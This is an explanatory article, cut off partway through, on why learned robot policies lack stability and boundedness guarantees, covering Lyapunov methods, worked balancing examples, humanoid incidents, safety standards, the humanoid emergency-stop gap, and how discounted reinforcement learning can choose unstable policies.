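# Why learned robot policies lack stability guarantees, and why that matters for safety

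## What do stability, boundedness and robustness mean for a robot?

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into commands for its motors. Control engineers call it a controller, and for most of their field's history they derived it by hand from equations of the machine's motion. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly fitted policies to data instead, through trial and error in simulation or by copying recorded human actions. They usually judge the result by how often the robot succeeds. Control engineers also want a proof that the moving robot will settle after a push, stay within known limits, and keep doing both when its motors are weaker or its load heavier than the designer assumed. Learned policies rarely come with such a proof. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the classical notions of stability well over a century ago, and a single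 worked example can show most of the ideas behind these proofs.

### The closed loop

The state of a robot is the list of numbers that, together with the commands and pushes still to come, fixes how it will move: joint angles, speeds, the tilt of the body. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the motion in time steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), with u(k) = π(x(k))

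Here x is the state, u the command, π the policy and w the disturbance. The disturbance includes gusts, shoves and slipping feet. It can also include any difference between the real robot and the model f. A real robot has to estimate its state from noisy sensors, but the definitions below leave this out.

The robot and its policy form a closed loop. Each command changes the state, and the next command depends on the new state, so a small error at one step can shrink or grow over later steps.

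Take the simplest loop that can go wrong. Let x be how far a balancing robot leans from upright, in some convenient unit, and let the lean double at every step if the motors do nothing:

x(k+1) = 2x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k), with u(k) = −K·x(k)

The number b is the strength of the motor, and the gain K is how hard the policy pushes back for a given lean. The doubling is plausible. In a lecture on unstable machines, Stein (2003) treats a balanced stick as a mass on top of a weightless rod, which tips over at a rate of √(g/L) for gravity g and length L. The lean of a one-metre stick therefore doubles about every 0.22 seconds, and that of a quarter-metre stick about every 0.11 seconds, which is why people can balance a broom on a palm but not a pencil.

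With b = 1 and K = 1.6, each step multiplies the lean by 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so a lean of 0.5 becomes 0.2, then 0.08, then 0.032. With K = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5, and after ten steps the lean is about 58 times its initial value. This weaker policy pushes in the correct direction at every step, so each command would look sensible on its own, but the robot would still fall over.

### Stability and Lyapunov's method

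An equilibrium is a state in which the undisturbed closed loop stays put; in the example it is x = 0, upright. Write |x| for the distance from it. The equilibrium is stable if a small push leads to a small deviation:

|x(k)| ≤ γ(|x(0)|) for all k ≥ 0 and every start closer than some distance r

where γ is a function that starts at zero and increases continuously. Asymptotic stability adds that the deviation dies out:

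|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k)

where β increases with the size of the initial push and falls to zero as k grows. For the gain 1.6, β is simply 0.4ᵏ·|x(0)|. A gain of 1 gives a multiplier of exactly 1, so the lean stays wherever the push left it. That loop is stable and not asymptotically stable.

The definitions are looser than the everyday meaning of "stable". If γ(r) = 10r, a robot can swing out to ten times the original push before it comes back and still count as stable.

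They are also local. The region of attraction is the set of starts from which the robot does return:

R = { x(0) : x(k) → 0 as k → ∞ }

Suppose that the motor cannot deliver a command larger than 1 in size. From a lean of 1, full effort gives 2·1 − 1 = 1, so the robot stays at that lean. From 1.01, the lean grows even at full effort, to 1.02, 1.04, 1.08 and 1.16, and no policy can reverse it. From 0.99, full effort reduces the lean to 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84, 0.68 and 0.36, after which the ordinary gain takes over and the robot recovers. The region of attraction therefore lies between −1 and 1, and near its edge a difference of 0.02 in the starting lean can determine whether the robot recovers or falls. Stein lists it as one of the basic facts of the subject that closed loops with unstable components are "only locally stable".

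How could anyone prove a claim about every start and all future time? Simulation cannot do it, since there are infinitely many starts and each run has to stop somewhere. Lyapunov's direct method replaces the runs with a check on one step. The engineer looks for a function V of the state, something like energy, that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step:

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) < 0 for every x(k) ≠ 0 in the region

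In the example V = x² will do. One step turns x² into 0.16x², whatever x was. The state after that step is again a state to which the same line of algebra applies, so the next step lowers V as well, and so does the one after it. V can only fall towards zero, and it takes the lean down with it. A physical picture is a marble in a bowl with friction. Nobody has to compute the marble's path to know where it ends up. (The full theorem, as Schoellig and colleagues state it, sandwiches V between two increasing functions of the distance and asks that each step lower V by at least a definite amount that depends on the distance. This rules out a V that keeps falling without ever reaching zero.)

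With the limited motor, x² still falls at every step when x is between −1 and 1, but it does not fall outside that interval. The certificate therefore covers only the interval. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the general rule that a local certificate does not apply to starting points outside its region, and that anyone who claims stability should name the domain, the assumptions and the sense of convergence.

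The hard part is finding V. Converse theorems show that, under mild conditions, every asymptotically stable loop has a Lyapunov function, but they give no practical way to construct it. For a robot that has thirty joints and makes and breaks contact with the ground, every attempt to find one may fail, yet the loop could still be stable.

### Boundedness under disturbances

A robot that someone keeps jostling never comes to rest, so asymptotic stability asks too much of it. The sensible demand is that its state stay within a known limit for as long as the jostling stays within one. In the example, let every disturbance be at most 0.1 in size. The worst case is a shove of 0.1 at every step, always in the same direction. Old shoves fade by a factor of 0.4 per step while new ones arrive, and the total is

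0.1 · (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.17

The general form of this calculation is input-to-state stability, a notion that the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced:

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |w| so far)

The β term holds the effect of the initial push and fades with time. The γ term holds the effect of the continuing disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size. If the disturbance is zero, the γ term vanishes and ordinary asymptotic stability remains, as both Schoellig and colleagues and *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) point out. This property also has a Lyapunov test, in which V may rise, but only by an amount that the disturbance accounts for. With V = |x| in the example, each step changes V by at most −0.6|x| + |w|, which is negative whenever the lean exceeds |w|/0.6, the same 0.17 as before.

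Is any of this needed, once a robot is known to be stable without disturbances? For linear loops it is not, because there stability implies boundedness automatically. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, has a short example to show that nonlinear loops are different. It runs in continuous time, with ẋ for the rate of change of x:

ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)·d

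With d = 0, the state decays exponentially. With the disturbance d = 1/√(2t+2), a state that starts at √2 follows √(2t+2) and grows without bound, even though the disturbance decays to zero. Under a constant disturbance of 1, the state reaches infinity in finite time.

This loop results from a standard design that cancels the machine's nonlinearity and applies feedback to what is left. Sontag repairs it by subtracting a further x from the command. That adds a −x³ term to the motion, which outweighs (x² + 1)·d when x is large. The two designs are equally stable when d is ignored, but only the repaired one keeps x bounded under a persistent disturbance. Sontag proved that such a redesign exists for a broad class of machines that some feedback law can stabilise.

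Motor limits also restrict which leans the balancing robot can recover from. If commands are capped at 1 and shoves can reach 0.1, the robot may not recover from a lean of 0.95, because a steady shove can increase the lean to 1.0 even when the motors push back at full effort. The edge of the recoverable region therefore drops from 1 to 0.9.

Engineers often model sensor noise with a bell curve, which sets no limit on how large the noise can be, so no fixed limit on the state can hold for all time. Schoellig and colleagues give weaker notions for this case, such as mean-square boundedness, which requires the average squared deviation to stay finite. In the example without a motor limit, and with independent noise at each step, the lean settles to a typical size about 1.09 times that of the noise, but given enough time it will exceed any fixed threshold.

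### Robustness

Everything so far supposed that b = 1. A drained battery lowers b and a lighter load may raise it. Robustness is the demand that stability or boundedness hold for every machine in a stated range:

for every b in the range B and every |w| ≤ W, the bound on |x(k)| holds

With the gain at 1.6 and no motor limit, the multiplier is 2 − 1.6b. The lean shrinks exactly when the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so b must be between 0.625 and 1.875. At b = 0.6 the motor is too weak, and the lean grows by 4% a step. At b = 2 the motor is so strong that the robot overcorrects, tipping to the opposite side at each step and leaning 20% further each time.

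Near the edges of the range, the robot is stable but recovers slowly. A designer who wants to cover b from 0.7 to 1.8 can guarantee only that the lean shrinks by 12% a step, which raises the limit on the lean under shoves of 0.1 from 0.17 to 0.1/0.12, or about 0.83. The policy and the shoves are the same, but the limit is about five times larger because the designer is uncertain about the motor.

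Robustness and boundedness are closely related. Sontag reports a theorem that a loop is input-to-state stable if and only if it has a stability margin, meaning that it stays stable under any state-dependent disturbance smaller than a limit that increases with distance from the equilibrium. In the example, the loop tolerates any such disturbance below 0.6|x|. A motor with b = 1.3 acts on the loop like a disturbance of 0.48|x|, so the theorem covers it without a separate analysis.

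A controller can only be called robust to a specified range of uncertainty. *Physical AI* states that no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary magnitude. A wide range also has a drawback, because designing for the worst case usually gives poor performance, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. Too much caution can itself be dangerous if it makes a vehicle too sluggish to swerve.

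### Why a stable robot can still be unsafe

An arm that returns to its target after every push is asymptotically stable. It settles there even if a person is standing at the target. Stability also does not constrain the route, so a stable robot's path to the goal may pass through an obstacle.

Control engineers treat safety as a separate property: the state must never leave a permitted set. One might hope to check this moment by moment, but Schoellig and colleagues stress that satisfying a limit now does not guarantee satisfying it later. Suppose that the balancing robot must never lean beyond 1.5, again with commands of at most 1. At a lean of 1.2 it is within the limit. It is also lost, since the best it can do is 1.4 and then 1.8. What the engineer needs is a smaller set that the robot never leaves, a property with the name forward invariance:

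if x(0) is in S, then x(k) is in S for all k ≥ 0

With shoves of up to 0.1, the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 is invariant for this robot and lies well inside the limit of 1.5. Control barrier functions certify invariance much as Lyapunov functions certify stability.

Invariance does not imply stability either. A robot mower can wander around a fenced lawn forever without leaving it or settling anywhere. A robot that works beside people generally needs both properties, and each needs its own proof.

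### "For all" and "on average"

Each formula above contains "for all" or "for every", applied to times, starts in a region, or disturbances and machines within a range. A guarantee in this sense is a theorem, so it rests on assumptions. Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. The balancing robot's guarantee depends on every one of its assumptions: the doubling per step, the range of b, the cap on commands, the bound on shoves, and a sensor that reads the lean correctly.

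Machine learning researchers usually report a different kind of number, the success rate. Suppose a hundred balancing robots have the gain 1.6, ninety-nine of them with b = 1 and one with b = 0.5. Given a small push and no motor limit, ninety-nine settle, so the success rate is 99%. The last robot's lean grows by 20% a step until it falls, and this happens every time it is switched on. The 99% is true and useful, but it doesn't identify which robot will fall or rule out a much lower success rate in a slightly different batch.

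Between the two lies a scale, which Brunke and colleagues set out for a quantity c that exceeds zero when the robot breaks a safety limit:

| Strength | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hard | c ≤ 0 at every step |
| Probabilistic | c ≤ 0 with probability at least p |
| Encouraged | a penalty for violations, or a cap on their expected total |

An expected total is an average over runs. A robot can meet it with one violent collision, provided that enough uneventful runs surround it.

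The main ways of training a policy all start with some kind of average to optimize. In reinforcement learning, the policy, usually a neural network, tries commands and receives a numerical reward at each step. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected (usually discounted) sum of rewards. Drones have learned to race this way, and four-legged robots have learned to walk. In a table of the closed-loop guarantees for each family of methods, Schoellig and colleagues enter "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the robot's motion.

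Most of that trial and error happens in simulators, which never match the real machine exactly. The common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as mass, friction and motor strength from run to run and trains a single policy to cope with all the variations. This makes up for part of the mismatch, but it is hard to know in advance how much task performance the policy will lose as a result.

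In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of an expert performing the task, without needing a reward. The expert is either a person or a slow but capable conventional controller. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to output the expert's command for each recorded state, just as an image classifier learns to output labels. Training minimises the average error over the recordings.

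A vision-language-action (VLA) model, such as π0, is a large neural network, often with billions of parameters, that takes in camera images and an instruction like "put the cup in the sink" and outputs robot actions. Developers train these models mainly by imitation and often add reinforcement learning.

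## Why do stability and boundedness matter for people near a robot?

Stability proofs matter when a robot is strong enough to injure people, because an unstable control loop tends to drive the motors to their full strength. A toy arm with a thumb-sized motor can oscillate without hurting anyone, whatever policy controls it, so the lack of a proof is not a safety problem there.

### How an unstable loop gains energy

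A marble in a bowl comes to rest because friction takes energy out of it. A motor can take energy out of a moving limb or put it in. The power that it delivers to a joint is

P = τ·ω

where τ is the torque and ω the joint's turning speed. When the torque opposes the motion, P is negative and the motor acts as a brake. When the two point the same way, the limb gains energy from the battery. A policy that reacts too late or too strongly keeps pushing after the limb has passed its target, so each swing can end up larger than the one before.

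When the balancing robot has the over-strong motor (b = 2), its lean grows by 20% at each step. The energy of a swing is proportional to the square of its size, so the energy grows by 44% per step. After ten steps, the swings are about 6 times as large and carry 38 times the energy. An initial error of half a degree, too small for an onlooker to notice, grows to 19 degrees after twenty steps.

Nothing in the loop's equation limits this growth. In a real machine, it usually stops when the motors reach maximum torque, a joint hits its end stop, or a limb hits something. The size of the final motion therefore depends little on the size of the first error.

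The H1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is 5.9 feet (1.8 metres) tall and has a mass of 47 kg, according to *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025). If it topples like a uniform rod, the fall releases about 415 joules and its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. If its joints go limp, it crumples instead and probably lands more slowly. A fall releases its energy only once, but an unstable control loop can keep drawing energy from the battery until somebody cuts the power. One watt-hour of battery charge is 3,600 joules, nearly nine times the energy of the fall.

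When a robot touches a person or a table, the contact changes the closed loop. A controller that holds a position acts like a spring between the robot's hand and the commanded point. If that point lies 2 cm inside a tabletop and the spring's stiffness is 5,000 newtons per metre, the hand presses with 100 newtons, compared with 10 newtons at a stiffness of 500. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that delays, high gains or flexibility missing from the model can make the contact force grow uncontrollably.

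The classical protection is passivity, the requirement that a robot never give out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has since taken in. One way to enforce it is an "energy tank", a software variable that tracks how much energy the controller can still add. Motions that add energy drain the tank, and when it is empty, the controller has to slow or soften the motion. Contact also makes stability harder to prove. Zhang and colleagues explain that the equations of motion switch abruptly between free movement, impact, sticking and sliding, and that a single smooth Lyapunov function often fails across those switches.

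### Limits that hold at every moment

People who share a space with a robot depend on limits on its speed, its force and how close it comes to them. Injury depends on the worst moment, so limiting the average doesn't protect them. A robot hand that presses with 200 newtons for one second and not at all for the next 39 averages only 5 newtons. Zhang and colleagues therefore want a force limit to cover the peak force, its rate of change and the total impulse.

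A programmer can cap the speed that a policy commands, but the feedback loop determines the arm's actual speed, which is part of the state. When Stein simulated a controller for an unstable research aircraft, the controlled loop was stable, but its response overshot the target by about 100%, even for small commands that caused no other trouble. A robot arm with the same overshoot and a speed command of 0.25 metres per second would reach 0.5 metres per second, with four times the kinetic energy. To protect people, the engineer therefore needs a numerical bound on how far the state can stray, as well as stability.

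Distance depends on the loop too. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum separation between a hazard and the sensor that detects an approaching person:

S = K·T + C

K is the assumed approach speed of a walking person, 1,600 mm per second. T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor reacts. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that a small humanoid took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to halt after receiving the command. A person walking at speed K covers 0.48 to 1.6 metres in that time. A barrier placed for the typical stopping time can therefore leave someone within the robot's reach during a slower stop, and without an upper limit on T, an engineer cannot calculate a safe distance for the barrier.

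### Stein's "Respect the Unstable"

Control engineers made this case long before anyone trained a humanoid robot. In his December 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein, who worked on aircraft controls at Honeywell, discussed machines that diverge without active control and treated this instability as roughly synonymous with danger. He also complained that his field had come to value abstract theorems over their physical consequences.

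He begins with the difficulty of controlling such machines, which he can quantify. Feedback cannot reduce the effect of disturbances at every frequency. If it reduces them at some, it amplifies them at others, and an integral that the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered fixes the balance. For a machine with one unstable mode it is

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π·p, taken over all frequencies ω from zero up

Here S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω, and p is the rate at which the uncontrolled machine diverges. This S is not the separation distance above. The right-hand side is zero for a stable machine, but for an unstable one it is positive under every stabilising controller, so amplification always outweighs reduction. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" because reducing the effect of disturbances at one frequency increases it at another, much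 as digging a hole leaves a mound elsewhere.

Real hardware responds faithfully only up to some frequency Ω, so nearly all the disturbance amplification that Bode's integral requires must occur below Ω. If it is spread evenly over that range, disturbances are amplified by a factor of e^(πp/Ω), where p is the rate at which the system tips over without control. Stein puts Ω at about 2 Hz for a person balancing a stick, which gives a factor of 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.8 for a quarter-metre one. As a rule of thumb, he recommends that Ω be at least ten times p. A humanoid whose mass sits 0.7 metres above its ankles, treated as a stick, tips over at a rate of about 3.7 per second, so its sensors, computer and motors should respond faithfully up to about 37 radians per second, or 6 Hz. Training does not remove this limit. For small motions around upright, a smooth neural-network policy behaves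 almost like a linear controller, so the integral applies to it as well.

Stein's second fact is that the controller of an unstable machine is critical to its operation. In an unstable aircraft, he says, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die". By his figures, even very good electronics fail once in 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours. Engineers improve on this by running several copies and taking a majority vote, which requires 2f + 1 copies to survive f failures. The vote cannot catch a design error that all the copies share, so the aircraft he describes carry backups with different hardware and different control laws. This is a serious weakness for a learned policy, because if the network produces a wrong command, three computers running it on the same input will all return that command and the vote will accept it.

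The third fact is that such loops are stable only locally. Stein concludes from this that engineers must check that the worst disturbance cannot push the loop out of its region of attraction, and must restrict what operators can command.

Stein's most detailed case is the Chernobyl reactor, which was stable at its normal output of 3,200 megawatts of heat. At low power, extra steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. The operating rules therefore forbade sustained running below 700 megawatts, but no hardware enforced them. On the night of the accident in 1986, the operators ran the reactor at 200 megawatts, withdrew most of the control rods and disabled automatic shutdown circuits. When steam began to build up, the power controller drove in the rods it had available at full speed. Stein called this "too little control authority, applied too slowly", and power rose to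 an estimated hundred times the rated level.

He calls this reading of the accident very simplified, and it leaves out a design fault that later investigators added, which was that the rods' graphite sections briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. His estimate of the divergence rate is still useful for comparison. He put it at 1.5 to 2 per second, about the same as for a three-metre broomstick balanced on end. A standing humanoid is shorter than that, so it tips over faster than Chernobyl's power grew.

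Stein's examples are the reactor, the stick and aircraft, including a Swedish fighter prototype that crashed on landing in 1989; none is a robot. His argument applies easily to a humanoid, which has to be kept balanced like the stick. It applies less well to an arm on a fixed base, which normally stops when its motors lose power and its brakes engage. The arm's operators can therefore protect themselves from a bad policy by cutting the power, as long as the switch works.

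### Humanoids that thrashed

Several videos from 2025 and 2026 show humanoids moving violently close to people. They are better evidence of the motion than of its cause.

The best-known clip began circulating in May 2025. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, an H1 hanging from a frame in an unidentified Chinese factory suddenly flailed its arms. Two engineers dodged the blows, one of them repositioned the suspension and switched the robot off, and nobody was hurt. Fox News' *Out-of-control robot steals show in unsettling viral video* reports only what the footage "appears to show". TechSpot noted that the video had no date and that Unitree had not commented on whether it was authentic or what went wrong.

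The explanations are guesses. heise online thought the cause was probably a coding error. New Atlas pointed out that the tether held the robot by its head, which could have disturbed its balance and sense of orientation. The robot may then have moved violently to correct for a fall that was not happening.

In July 2025 Cix Liv of REK, a company that stages robot fights, posted a different video, in which a hanging Unitree robot thrashed until its crane fell over. Liv gave a more specific explanation, blaming his own team: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Ngo, who treats the May and July events as separate, reports that nobody had independently verified the July clip. Futurism could not rule out a publicity stunt. It also thought the robot was a G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid, while Ngo identifies it as an H1.

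Liv's account is physically plausible. A balancing policy keeps the body upright by pushing against the floor, but in the air the same commands hardly move it. In the balancing example, this would reduce b almost to zero, far below the 0.625 needed with a gain of 1.6. The tilt would persist, and the policy would keep making corrections that cannot work.

We can only infer from the two clips that the motion was unstable in the sense of the definitions. A faulty sensor could produce the same footage, and so could a wrong command that stable joint controllers carried out accurately. An investigator would need the robot's logs of joint angles, sensor readings and commands to tell these causes apart.

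Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a clip from February 2026 in which a Unitree G1 lost its balance at a show in China, hit the ground and thrashed. It kicked a man in the nose, apparently its operator, who had tried to catch it. Eren Chen, who shared the clip, blamed reinforcement learning that trains the robot to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Chen says he works for another robot maker, Booster Robotics, and Landymore quotes no explanation from Unitree. If Chen is right, the kick may have been part of a recovery that worked as trained, under a reward that did not account for a person within reach.

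A stable robot can still kick someone. Reports in the AI Incident Database describe a robot that kicked a boy in the abdomen during a performance in Xinjiang in June 2026, and they do not mention a loss of balance. A stability proof would not have protected him, but an enforced minimum distance between the robot and spectators might have.

### What the safety standards require

Machinery standards instead rate the equipment that stops a machine when something goes wrong. ISO 13849-1 does this for each safety function, such as "stop when someone crosses this line". An engineer assesses the equipment's redundancy, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, what share of failures its self-checks detect, and whether one cause could disable several parts at once. The result is a probability of dangerous failure per hour, which corresponds to a performance level from a to e. Level e, the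 strictest, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL), where SIL 3 is roughly equivalent to level e.

Developers of robot models report something very different. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from 2026, published models typically succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts on controlled benchmarks. The institute does not worry much about failures at this rate, because a company whose robots fail so often will have nothing to sell. That is probably correct, but market pressure may ease once customers are satisfied. A robot that runs all day and has one dangerous failure a month might satisfy many of them, yet it would be over ten thousand times too unreliable for level e. (Most failed tasks hurt nobody, so a success rate does not translate directly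 into a rate of dangerous failures.)

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard that ISO revised in 2025, and the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 together define four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. The robot can halt under monitoring while a person is present, the person can guide it by hand, it can slow down as people approach, or the designer can limit its power and force so that contact does not injure anyone. Ding and colleagues observe that this framework assumes that a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power, and that engineers already know its stopping behaviour.

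A robot that has to balance does not fit that assumption. An ISO working group has been drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. Ding and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still found no dedicated, harmonised safety standard for industrial humanoids. In the European Union, a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard can presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements.

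In 2023 the EU adopted Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 to replace a 2006 directive. The adopted text applies from January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this phrase covers a network whose weights are fixed after training. Research has given standards writers little help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety, fewer address standardisation, and the standards lag behind the technology.

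### The fail-passive gap

For most machines, the last resort is to cut the power. The standard EN 60204-1 calls this a Category 0 stop, after which the machine coasts or brakes to a standstill. It then stays safe without energy or computation, even if everything else breaks. But a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. Its safe state is standing still, which requires its sensors, motors and policy to work. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch the fail-passive gap, and they built a work cell to find where in an emergency-stop chain it lies.

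In the 3 by 1.5 metre cell, a Unitree G1 walks between two stations along a conveyor, where it picks up and puts down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it) guards the open side. When a person breaks the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated industrial controller sends a stop message by radio. Ordinary software on the robot's onboard computer then commands Unitree's balancing policy to halt and stand. The messages carry sequence numbers and checksums, and a watchdog timer triggers the same halt if messages stop arriving.

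Engineers divide such a chain into detection, evaluation and reaction. For comparison, the study uses Siemens's published calculation for a conventional emergency stop, where two monitored contactors (heavy switches that disconnect the motors) carry out the reaction.

| Part of the chain | Conventional machine: dangerous failures per hour | G1 cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ (stop button) | Light curtain and stop button; established methods apply |
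| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ (safety controller) | Safety controller; established methods apply |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ (two contactors) | Onboard software and balancing policy; no figure exists |

The conventional chain totals 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 15,000 years of continuous operation. This is comfortably within level e. The G1 cell has no total because it is missing one of the three terms, the one that contactors make easy to determine on an ordinary machine.

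The halt is also the weak point in the response time, taking 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, most of the total. Before it, detection takes 11 milliseconds, the input module 4 to 10, the safety controller 15 to 40, the radio link 30 to 39 in normal use, and reception on the robot 5 to 20. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks nearly 1.8 metres, more than the length of the cell's shorter side. That total appears to use the normal radio delay, but the watchdog allows up to 192 milliseconds, which would raise the total to about 1.27 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which the standard formula leaves out.

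Practical tests covered one kind of fault, a lost radio connection. The connection was cut in four different ways, three times each, and in all twelve trials the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that the mechanism works, but twelve trials are far too few to establish much about its reliability. A robot that fell in one stop in ten would still pass twelve in a row more than a quarter of the time. The full curve of stopping distance against speed, the rate of false alarms and the tolerance to lost radio packets are left to a later study.

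The safety argument includes no claim of level e or SIL 3 for the whole system, or of any failure probability for the robot's side of the chain. The conventional figures illustrate the method, and nobody has yet recalculated them for the devices in this cell. The software that receives the stop message runs on a computer without a safety rating, so it is not certified either. The argument also excludes the robot's laser-based obstacle stop because its reliability and independence have not been established.

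They also don't specify the type of stop, though they tentatively compare it to Category 1, a controlled stop under power. In EN 60204-1, however, a Category 1 stop ends with the power off. A robot that stays powered to keep standing fits Category 2 better, and the standard does not accept Category 2 for an emergency stop.

An abrupt halt can knock the robot over, so braking harder does not solve the problem. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, which sets a minimum stopping time. A safe stop requires every state that occurs during normal work to lie in the region of attraction of standing still. It also requires limits on how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping.

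A hand-derived balance controller would face the same gap, since it also needs power. Its designer may at least have equations for estimating that region, whereas a learned policy usually comes with only a record of trials. Even a complete stability proof would not supply the failure probability missing from the table, because the proof would cover a policy running correctly on working hardware, and the failure probability concerns hardware that breaks. Certification would need both the proof and the probability. For now, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting how often the safety system triggers a stop, keeping the walking speed within what the robot can recover from, and treating any fault in the balancing policy as a fall from which people need physical protection.

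## Why can a policy trained for reward be unstable?

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest score, and that policy can be unstable. A diverging robot often scores badly, so the best policy is often stable even if stability was never required. But the score is summed over time and averaged over simulated robots, and a diverging motion can have very little weight in either the sum or the average. Engineers assumed that optimal controllers were stable long before machine learning. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, recall Rudolf Kalman's 1960 complaint that people "tacitly and incorrectly" made this assumption.

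### Discounting later costs

Take the balancing robot with b = 1 and no shoves, so that x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), and charge it at each step for its lean and its motor effort. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) Training looks for the policy that minimises

J = Σ γᵏ·(x(k)² + u(k)²), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a cost k steps ahead has only γᵏ times the weight of the same cost now. Discounting helps keep the infinite sum finite. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small γ can also let a learning algorithm work with less data.

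Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, used exactly this equation and cost as an example. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, restate it. The optimal policy is a fixed gain, u = −K·x, and its total cost from a starting lean x₀ is P·x₀², where P is the positive root of

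γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0

Under this policy, each step multiplies the lean by 2/(1 + γP). The multiplier is below 1 only when γP exceeds 1, which happens exactly when γ is greater than 1/3.

| Discount factor γ | Optimal gain K | Lean after one step | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.38·x₀ | 2.24·x₀² |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00·x₀ | 3.00·x₀² |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.72·x₀ | 3.56·x₀² |
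| 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.39·x₀ | 4.23·x₀² |

At γ = 0.2, the optimal policy lets the lean grow by 38% a step, to about 25 times its initial value after ten steps. The total cost stays finite because the squared lean grows by a factor of 1.91 per step while its weight in the total falls by a factor of 5, so each step adds only 38% as much as the step before. Any gain that stabilises the robot would give a higher total cost, above 2.5·x₀². A training algorithm that worked perfectly would therefore choose a gain that makes the robot fall over.

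A high discount factor prevents this particular failure. At 0.99, a common setting, the optimal policy reduces the lean to 39% of its previous value at every step, nearly the same as with no discounting. The theorem of Postoyan and colleagues also covers nonlinear machines. For any bounded set of starting states and any tolerance around the target, a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the optimal policy bring the state within that tolerance. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) extends this to machines with random disturbances, but shows only that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target.

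These theorems require that some policy can control the machine at a limited cost and that the cost reflects any growth of the state. If the balancing robot's cost included only effort, u², the lowest-cost policy at every discount factor would be to do nothing and fall over.

How close to 1 is close enough also depends on how often the policy acts, because γ applies per step and not per second. Suppose that the same robot keeps the same cost weights but issues n commands, each held until the next, in the time its lean takes to double. The threshold for γ then rises from 1/3 to

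1 / (2·2^(1/n) − 1)

For ten commands the threshold is 0.87. Balancing a one-metre stick, whose lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds, requires γ above 0.89 at 50 commands per second and above 0.988 at 500. At 1,000 the threshold is 0.994, so a γ of 0.99 is too low, and the optimal policy for that γ lets the lean double about every half second. A designer who raises the command rate should move γ closer to 1 as well.

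Raising γ can sometimes make the optimal policy unstable. De Brusse and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the optimal policy is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that.

### Why the value function need not be a Lyapunov function

The value function V gives the total discounted cost of starting from each state. In the balancing example it is P·x², which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so it looks like the energy-like function that Lyapunov's method asks for. Whether it falls at every step is another matter. The cost from now on is this step's cost ℓ plus the discounted cost from the next state:

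V(x(k)) = ℓ(k) + γ·V(x(k+1))

This is Bellman's equation for the policy. Rearranged, it reads

V(x(k+1)) = (V(x(k)) − ℓ(k)) / γ

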